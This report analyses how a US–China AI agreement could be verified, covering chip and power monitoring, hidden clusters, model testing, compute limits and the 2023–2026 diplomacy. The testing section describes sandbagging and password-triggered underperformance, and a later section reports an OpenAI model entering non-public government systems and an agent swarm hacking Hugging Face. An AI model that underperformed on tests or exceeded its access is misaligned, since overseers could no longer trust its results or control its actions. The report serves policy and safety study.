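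Amodo estimated that wiping a server with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips could take more than 24 hours, or about 43 minutes if the disks are not wiped. In one test, a disk that was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took more than an hour and a half to fill. Amodo also corrected its first published times, which had left out part of a security requirement.

Memory wipes may have to be much more frequent to be useful. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes for checking ordinary use would still let developers keep training. It suggests that stricter measures could delay progress by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. Governments could, for example, require memory to be wiped every few minutes, make operators account for more than 95 per cent of their computation, or have outputs checked so thoroughly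 that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could carry hidden data.

The two governments would also have to agree on where to repeat the work. An American company would not send its model to a Chinese computer, and Chinese officials would not accept a result from a computer that only Americans controlled. The jointly inspected data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would solve this problem, but Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that tries to do without mutually trusted computing. Powerful chips that only one side trusts would repeat the work in an isolated room. Much simpler devices, which engineers could inspect more easily than a modern AI chip, would compare the results and control what information could leave.

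### How close are these methods to use?

Three reports from 2024 and 2025 assess whether these methods could support an agreement between states. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six "layers", three that rely on equipment and three on people.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a trustworthy record of what they run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
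| Network taps | Devices record traffic for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers estimate total computing and repeat some of the declared work | Verifiers would probably need separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | A cheat may need only a few loyal accomplices |
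| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries may not be able to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would be much harder to evade. If three layers each missed half of all violations and did so independently, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But the layers might not be fully independent, because a state that kept a whole site secret could avoid all three equipment layers at once.

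Most of the equipment is not ready, according to all three reports. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers solve many problems, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart, writing in November 2024, think most methods other than physical inspections need years of research. Harack and colleagues say that rules on data centres were not verifiable in 2025 but could be after five years of serious work. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because Scher also co-wrote Harack's report and Miles Brundage worked on both Harack's and Baker's.

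Scher and Thiergart disagree more with Harack and colleagues about what a state could do quickly. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement, and argue that access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors can enter every data centre, count the chips and question the staff, they have less need for a perfect sensor. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement might have to cover even the computers that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for secret work, which governments would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors see. So Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if the world needs it very soon, while Harack and colleagues would wait for better equipment.

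The two groups also disagree about whether small sites need monitoring. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so monitors would have to cover small sites too. This would make verification considerably more expensive, since every extra site needs equipment and inspectors.

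Nobody knows what the whole system would cost. Harack and colleagues expect that some agreements will require major investments in new infrastructure. The UN board found that experts' estimates for verification hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even a few hundred million dollars would be small compared with what companies spend on AI data centres, so money is probably less of an obstacle than time and trust.

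### Trials of complete systems

A method that works by itself can still fail when engineers combine it with others in a working data centre. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with the checking method from *DiFR* on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm also hosted the chips that Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp used, so much of the recent evidence comes from the same equipment.

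Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises Amodo's assessment of the field. The algorithms for repeating work have improved a lot, but Amodo rates several practical tasks as "not on track", including securing the computers that repeat the work and proving that taps are properly installed. Outside experts had not begun trying to break a complete system of this kind.

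Lucid aims to install a complete system and have it attacked within 18 months. It is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute in Europe that uses its computers for real work. The equipment will check claims about where the chips are, how people use them and which model is loaded. The institute's experts will try to defeat it by forging attestations, falsifying power readings and tampering with the hardware. Lucid cannot review their plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails.

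Lucid aims, among other things, to use the chips' power consumption to estimate how much computing they have done, with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That would be useful progress, but it would not be accurate enough on its own to detect a forbidden run at the site with 100,000 B200s, because the run would use only 3.5 per cent of the site's capacity for a year. Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips. Every server would need extra devices, and inspectors would have to confirm that none had been bypassed. Lucid also cannot verify what happens on undeclared chips.

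## What chip monitoring cannot see

If inspectors had counted every declared AI chip in the United States and China and knew what each one computed last year, they could tell whether a company had carried out a training run above the agreed limit. They still wouldn't know whether the finished model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether a smaller run this year could produce a model just as dangerous. Nor would they know what is running on undeclared chips, or whether an officer really decides when a drone fires.

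### What a test result proves

Suppose a company in Shanghai reports that its new model scored low on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. American officials would want to know whether the company tested the model it is now selling, whether it ran the test honestly, and whether a low score means the model can't help.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a *trusted execution environment* for the first two questions. This is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. The company would load its model and the Americans their questions. The chip would run the test and release the result with an attestation of which model it had tested. Later, the chips serving the company's customers would attest to which model they were running, and the Americans could check that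 the digital fingerprints matched. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but they shared the UN board's doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a state.

Changing a single parameter changes a model's fingerprint, so a company that adjusts its model every few weeks would have to keep repeating the test or persuade the other side that each change was harmless. Even if the fingerprint matches, a model that is harmless alone may be dangerous with a search engine and several hours to work on a problem, so a useful certificate would also have to cover the software around the model and the computing time users can give it.

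The company must not see the questions in advance, or it could train the model to fail them. Harack and colleagues recommend transparent testing equipment and secret test content. The company could inspect the program that runs the test without reading the questions. It might still fear that some questions would expose its trade secrets, although a test that reports only one score would reveal little.

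A low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may be performing below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail dangerous questions unless the prompt contains a password, and a model might also underperform without its developer intending it. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues cite studies in which models exploited unintended shortcuts and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts. Those findings are a reason not to assume that a model always does as well as it can, though they don't show that models fail danger tests on purpose.

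A test is therefore better evidence of danger than of safety. One correct recipe shows that a model can produce it, but even a thousand failures don't rule that out, because the model might succeed with a different prompt or a little more training. Inspectors could ask for several weeks to bring out hidden abilities, but they would learn a lot about the model in the process. Scher and Thiergart think many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security and authenticity problems, because the science of testing is still young.

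They also suggest training models to refuse any work that would violate an international agreement. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of 2024, but warn that for much more capable systems it may be as hard as the general problem of making AI do what its developers intend.

### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

A fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations permits more capable systems over time, because better data and training methods let developers reach the same level of capability with less computing. If the amount they need falls threefold a year, negotiators must cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep the permitted capability the same.

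The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is faster, with a best guess of tenfold a year. That includes improvements in the extra training that follows a model's main run. At that rate, the limit must fall to 10²⁴ after two years. But the estimate's 80 per cent range is twofold to fiftyfold, so negotiators who trusted it still wouldn't know whether to divide their limit by 4 or by 2,500 over those two years.

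The range is wide because researchers have to work backwards from released models, and companies often don't disclose how much compute each one took. Researchers also need a test that stays useful for years, but models soon master most tests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running models instead of training them. It finds that the price of a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms.

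MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least compute so far and measures how quickly the compute required fell. Epoch AI warns that such trends are often based on a handful of models, and that the same approach has produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold progress a year.

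States could try to slow the decline by restricting research, as MIRI's draft treaty would. Inspectors would help enforce the restrictions by checking the methods used in permitted runs, and Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that efficiency would improve by only 50 per cent a year under such restrictions, but this figure is little more than a guess because nobody has tried them on AI.

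*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that faster progress also makes dangerous training possible on clusters too small to monitor. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored can do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a five-hundredth of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs today. The table shows how soon such a cluster could match that run with a year's work.

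| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Equivalent of a 10²⁶ limit after two years | When 16 chips would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Assumption for a world with research limits | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | After 15 years |
| 2.7-fold | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | After 6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁴ | After 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's high estimate | 2.8 × 10²² | After 1.5 years |

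The last column may be too alarming. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. For runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient in a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the whole field. If the same pattern holds for today's much larger runs, a small hidden cluster would gain less from new methods than the field average. But Epoch AI notes that the experiments behind this finding used no more than 10¹⁸ operations.

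A hidden project could also save compute by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. The project could copy a legal model's abilities this way, but it would have more trouble going beyond them.

Developers can also add capability after training by letting a finished model use more compute on each problem. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more to train it. If the trade also works in reverse, a developer willing to use ten times as much compute on each answer could train with a tenth or even a hundredth as much. That would be too expensive for a company with millions of customers, but a state that wanted a few hundred good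 answers about weapons could easily afford it.

Daley accepts that training compute is not a permanent measure of danger, but defends it as a near-term warning indicator and expects what is monitored to change with the technology. The example agreement could handle such changes better than a ban could, because lowering its threshold would require more companies to declare their training runs without stopping any of them.

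### How large a cluster could a state hide?

Even an up-to-date limit applies only to chips that monitors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers that look too large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one trial, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

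Nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote the study, could not rule out a state hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

Sales records offer another way to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling makes the records less reliable, especially for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. If China declared these chips under an agreement, American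 officials would have no sales records to check the declaration against.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its plan for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI assumes that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the plan. The project calculates that a secret programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

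The project explains part of its reasoning in a follow-up to *Plan A*. It estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a programme with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would move about 26 times more slowly than one with all of it, and would need about 13 years to make six months of the larger programme's progress. Using the project's range for the slowdown, it would need 5 to 22 years. The project's members disagreed about covert programmes while writing the plan, and they remain very uncertain.

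Breaking the example agreement would take much less time. The missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100 and all worked together efficiently, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. A hidden stock too small to win a race to superintelligence could still produce a forbidden model.

### Would anyone find it in time?

To avoid detection by satellite, a cheat could divide those 300,000 chips among at least 30 sites, or use far fewer chips in far smaller groups. Parshall studied whether the American power grid would reveal such small groups. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. If it has its own meter, the steady load stands out, because most businesses use less power when they close. British Columbia's electricity company, BC Hydro, looked for cannabis growers who were stealing about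 that much power per site. It compared the power entering each part of the network with the readings on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

A more careful cheat would hide each cluster behind the meter of a large factory or office building. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide a 16-chip cluster. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 of these clusters to finish in two years. If inspectors visited 2,649 sites a year at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster by the end of the run, and about a 78 per cent chance by the halfway point. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year for the same odds, nearly as many as the American workplace safety agency makes. As training becomes more efficient, a cheat needs fewer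 clusters and the search becomes much harder.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every cluster they visit and can trust the power company's data. That may be realistic for an American agency looking for a private group in the United States, but in China a cheating government might also control the meters. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to admit thousands of foreign inspectors to its factories. Each government would have to search its own territory and then convince the other that it had searched properly. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

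Other sources of evidence have similar gaps. The table draws partly on the evasion techniques listed in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

| Evidence | When it could give warning | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | During construction of a large site | Build small or underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Power data | Soon after a cluster starts running | Use a large host, or build inside a power station |
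| Supply records | When chips go missing | Smuggle chips, keep old ones or make its own |
| Spies and whistleblowers | At any time, or never | Keep the team small and watch it closely |

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state might completely conceal a large data centre on the seabed once it was running. But satellite monitoring of shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably detect its construction, or the frequent maintenance that large training runs need.

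Maintenance and construction also mean more people know the secret. For the 131 small clusters, Parshall expects at least one or two full-time technicians, besides the electricians, internet suppliers and building staff who might notice something odd. Money could persuade some of them to talk. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and three people who reported Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But a state can stop its employees from contacting inspectors, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests regular in-person interviews.

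Published estimates cover the possible size of a hidden cluster much more thoroughly than the time it would take to find one. The more chips a cluster has, the less time there is to detect a training run. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes only about 29 days. Satellites would give useful warning if they spotted a site of that size during construction, but an employee who took a month to decide to report the run would be too late. Once training ends, copying a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 over a 25-gigabit link takes about seven minutes.

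### Human control of weapons

Chip counts help even less in verifying Trump and Xi's promise in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. A drone can run its software on a single small chip. Inspectors cannot keep the drone in a monitored building because it has to move and fight, and a software update can invalidate their findings within minutes.

Harack and colleagues are generally optimistic about verification, but less so about detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. They say that technical limits and political sensitivity make it "extremely challenging to design acceptable verification". They expect that even after five years of serious effort, such rules would be verifiable only to a limited extent. A target-ranking system that runs on servers at a headquarters might be technically easier to monitor than a drone, but armed forces would probably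 guard it just as closely.

Even if each government could see the other's software, they might disagree about what counts as human control. Suppose a system proposes 200 targets an hour and one officer must approve each of them. The officer has 18 seconds per target, and the records show a human decision every time. One government could call this human control while the other calls it a formality. They would need a more specific rule to verify, such as a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of targets per officer.

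Some partial measures would be easier to accept. For example, the two armed forces could exchange doctrine, meaning the written rules on who may approve an attack and when a weapon must break one off. This would reveal differences in what each side means by control before a crisis. It would not show whether officers follow the rules under pressure.

Rival states could also invite each other to watch weapons tests. Visitors might see a drone wait for permission to fire and return home when its operator cut the connection. They would learn that the drone can work this way, but not that it will carry the same software in a war. To check that, they would have to pick weapons at random from the host's stock and compare the software with the version used in the test. Few armed forces would let a rival connect equipment to their weapons.

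Logs opened only after an incident would expose less. Each weapon would record the targets its software proposed, the operator's responses and the software version. Its owner would regularly send the other government a digital fingerprint of the log. If a drone fired on a foreign ship in peacetime, the owner could open the records for those few minutes and prove they were unaltered. The owner could still switch off the recorder or refuse to open the log, although a refusal would look suspicious. Such logs would be most useful after a real accident, when the owner wants to prove it did not order the attack.

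### Does cheating have to be impossible?

Daley writes that "we will not prove the negative." He thinks monitors only need to detect "consequential cheating" early enough for the other side to respond, which is close to the "adequate" standard that American officials applied to arms treaties in the 1970s.

Parshall gives a simple condition for when the risk is enough to deter a rational state. It will cheat only if

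chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a detection rate of 50 per cent is enough to deter it. At 95 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. A government that expects a lasting monopoly might believe the gain is that large, especially if it doubts that anyone would punish it.

Hiding also slows a cheating state down, because its secret programme has fewer chips and people and cannot easily buy more chips. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if monitors control the production of new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. The AI Futures Project would widen the gap between declared and secret programmes by letting declared computing grow while limiting new training methods, which, unlike chips, can leak to a secret programme.

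Daley's standard is realistic for large training runs, which need a lot of equipment and time. It is much harder to meet for a rigged safety test or a change to a drone's software, since either could take little equipment or time. Even for training runs, the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model will keep shrinking. Astral Codex Ten predicts that agreements between states that don't trust each other will become impossible once a university's computers can train one. The post therefore argues that the two countries should get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two. They would have that long only if they also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

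## What the United States and China have agreed while competing

Since 2023 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about accidents and, by one account, to keep people involved in military decisions. They have also restricted each other's technology throughout that time, sometimes in the same week. No agreement between them limits the size of a training run or lets a foreign inspector into a data centre.

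### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, at the first international AI safety summit, in England, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but they set no limits. The United States had tightened its chip export controls about two weeks earlier.

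Later that month President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. On the day of the talks, Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would rise from 25 to 50 per cent.

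Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so it didn't have to change anything, but it gained a public commitment from China. Sixteen days later, the United States restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

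### Beijing in May

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 put AI back on the agenda. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations would draw up a protocol of best practices to stop hostile non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. In the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of this lead. He offered no evidence for the second claim, and Chinese leaders may simply worry about terrorists for the same reasons American leaders do.

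*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. The leaders did agree to build a relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by the term, with Washington promoting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity".

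CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that China also wanted to gain time by extending the trade truce and heading off new tariffs and export controls. If so, the talks have achieved less than Beijing hoped, since the United States later announced a major chip rule three days before another summit.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". Twelve days later, Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok report that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.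 The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the wider trade consultations as candid and constructive.

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". That phrase sounds like a complaint about chip controls. By Beijing's account, Trump replied that AI affects the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it.

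The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts side by side. They are nearly identical, though the Americans said the next exchange would take place "by" November and the Chinese said "in" November.

The two accounts differ more noticeably over what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. But the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. This discrepancy is a reason to check whether Beijing repeats a White House claim before treating it as a joint commitment, even though the name itself hardly matters.

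The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details.

Three weeks after the summit, on 16 October, China proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect,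 companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of its controls was to prevent misuse. The United States gives similar reasons for its controls. A licence requirement can keep a dangerous model from criminals and a valuable one from competitors, so the stated aim doesn't show which purpose matters more.

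### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented computing, which took effect on the day of the meeting.

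In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). These positions are partly compatible, because a president can oppose worldwide regulation and still want to talk directly with Beijing. But China has also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which Trump's remarks seem to rule out.

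The most important result, if both sides accept it, concerns the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, AsiaOne reported, he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

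These are different promises. If a general orders an attack and 500 drones then pick their own targets, the last version allows it because a human launched the operation. The first version would apply to every target. Neither version specifies whether the human has to make the decision or only take some part in it.

Beijing's account does not confirm any of these versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the leaders. Xi had said much the same at the White House in September. His words are compatible with Bessent's, and the leaders may have agreed more in private than Xinhua reported.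 But both governments reported the promise about nuclear weapons after Lima, whereas the public evidence for the Shenzhen promise is one American official's description.

The two governments might agree on a sentence and still disagree about what it means. A Pentagon directive from January 2023 told designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other features, act without human intervention throughout a mission and cannot be stopped. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch might not fit that description. The Chinese government could then keep such a drone and say that humans controlled it, while American officials argued over whether it met the Pentagon's standard.

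### What each promise requires

The table covers the main commitments since 2023. None of the published accounts includes a formal penalty, so the last column gives the most likely practical result of a breach.

| Commitment | How specific is it? | Threshold | Who would check? | Likely result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | General aims | None | Nobody | Criticism at most |
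| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | One decision about one kind of weapon | Any use | Nobody, apart from spies | Alarm, if anyone found out |
| Protocol on non-state misuse, May 2026 | Subject announced, contents unpublished | None announced | Nobody named | Unclear |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | A meeting due in November | Not needed | Anyone can see whether officials meet | The talks lapse, as after Geneva |
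| Incident channel, September 2026 | A purpose without a published procedure | "Incident" is undefined | Nobody named | An accident may look like an attack |
| Memorandum on military crises, September 2026 | A promise to sign a document | Not needed | Anyone can see whether they sign | The older channels remain |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Depends on which version Bessent meant | "Major" is undefined | Nobody named | A protest, if anyone could prove it |

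An outsider could easily check two of these commitments, one to hold a meeting and the other to sign a paper. Even checking the meeting is not straightforward. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the AI dialogue due that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so he may have counted the summit as the meeting.

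The United States and China have so far not agreed on compute thresholds, mandatory tests or a halt, which are the commitments that most research on verification is about.

### When would anyone use the incident channel?

Two incidents show why the definition matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents working as an autonomous swarm hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

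Whether the United States should have told China about either incident depends on what counts as reportable. In September Bessent described the channel as a way to report incidents that could threaten national security. By that standard, the United States could have kept quiet about the Australian case, which did not affect China and involved only statistics. In November he spoke of serious incidents involving either government's models, which might well include the hack. A definition based on harm to the other country would lead to few calls, while one based on what the model did would lead to more and would require each government to disclose failures it would rather not discuss.

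The public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what either side should do after an alert, or what a notice must contain. A message that "one of our models is behaving unexpectedly" would be of little use to a network operator in Shanghai, who needs to know which addresses the traffic is coming from and how to block it. But those details might reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it exploited.

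Companies will usually learn of an incident before governments do. If an American laboratory investigates for two days before it calls Washington, the warning will reach Beijing two days late even if the line between the governments works perfectly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a missing element. Each government could fix this without the other's agreement by passing domestic rules that require companies to report incidents quickly.

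Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical fault as an attack. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends limiting the channel to technical information and using it regularly outside emergencies, so that the people at each end know each other and the equipment works. The channel would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, which makes it easier to accept but also means that a government could stay silent about an escaped model without breaking any rule.

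### Calls that went unanswered

The two countries already have emergency telephone lines between their presidents, agreed in 1998, and between their defence ministries, agreed in 2008. Getting anyone to answer calls on these lines has been difficult.

American officials have had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts during crises. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, President Clinton wanted to apologise, but Jiang Zemin did not take his call for about a week. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats tried for hours to reach a senior Chinese official. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

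The hotline between Washington and Moscow had a better start. The two governments set it up in 1963 because diplomatic messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. According to Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's messenger. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used the hotline to explain that aircraft from their Mediterranean fleet were going to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. An AI incident channel should serve a very similar purpose. But the Soviet hotline was needed to make communication faster, and the main problem with the lines between the United States and China has been the lack of someone willing to talk.

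The silence has several possible explanations, with different implications for AI. Chinese officials may not want to say anything until the top leadership has settled on a position. That could take days, which is too long if a model is spreading through computer networks. China may also refuse a call as a protest, as it did over the balloon. And American officials say some of their Chinese counterparts have compared crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver, meaning that the United States would take more risks near China's coast if it could always explain itself afterwards. The similar worry for AI would be that companies test dangerous systems less carefully because their governments can apologise quickly.

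An expert quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) is more hopeful, saying that when China fears escalation, it typically prefers private, direct communication between the two governments. On this view, Chinese leaders left calls unanswered in 1999 and 2023 because they did not expect a war. Even if he is right, a caller who gets no answer cannot tell whether Chinese leaders are calm, angry or confused.

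The Belgrade case is the most worrying precedent because the country trying to explain the accident had also caused it. If an American model began attacking Chinese power companies, Washington would be in the same position and would have less time to explain.

Regular meetings might help. IAPS cites the two armed forces' talks on maritime safety as proof that rivals can sustain a dialogue if it is narrow, routine and useful to both. Those talks had run for many years, but China cancelled them in August 2022, when relations were at their worst after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They did not resume until 2024. There is also little evidence on whether hotlines work. *Call me maybe*, a review for a philanthropic organisation, finds a clear theory of how they should prevent wars but little data to test it.

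### Coordination or cheap talk?

Optimists can point out that neither the model-copying accusations of 8 September nor the chip rule in November ended the talks or stopped the leaders from meeting. In 2022, by contrast, a single visit to Taiwan was enough to shut down several channels. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only that the two countries admit they share vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

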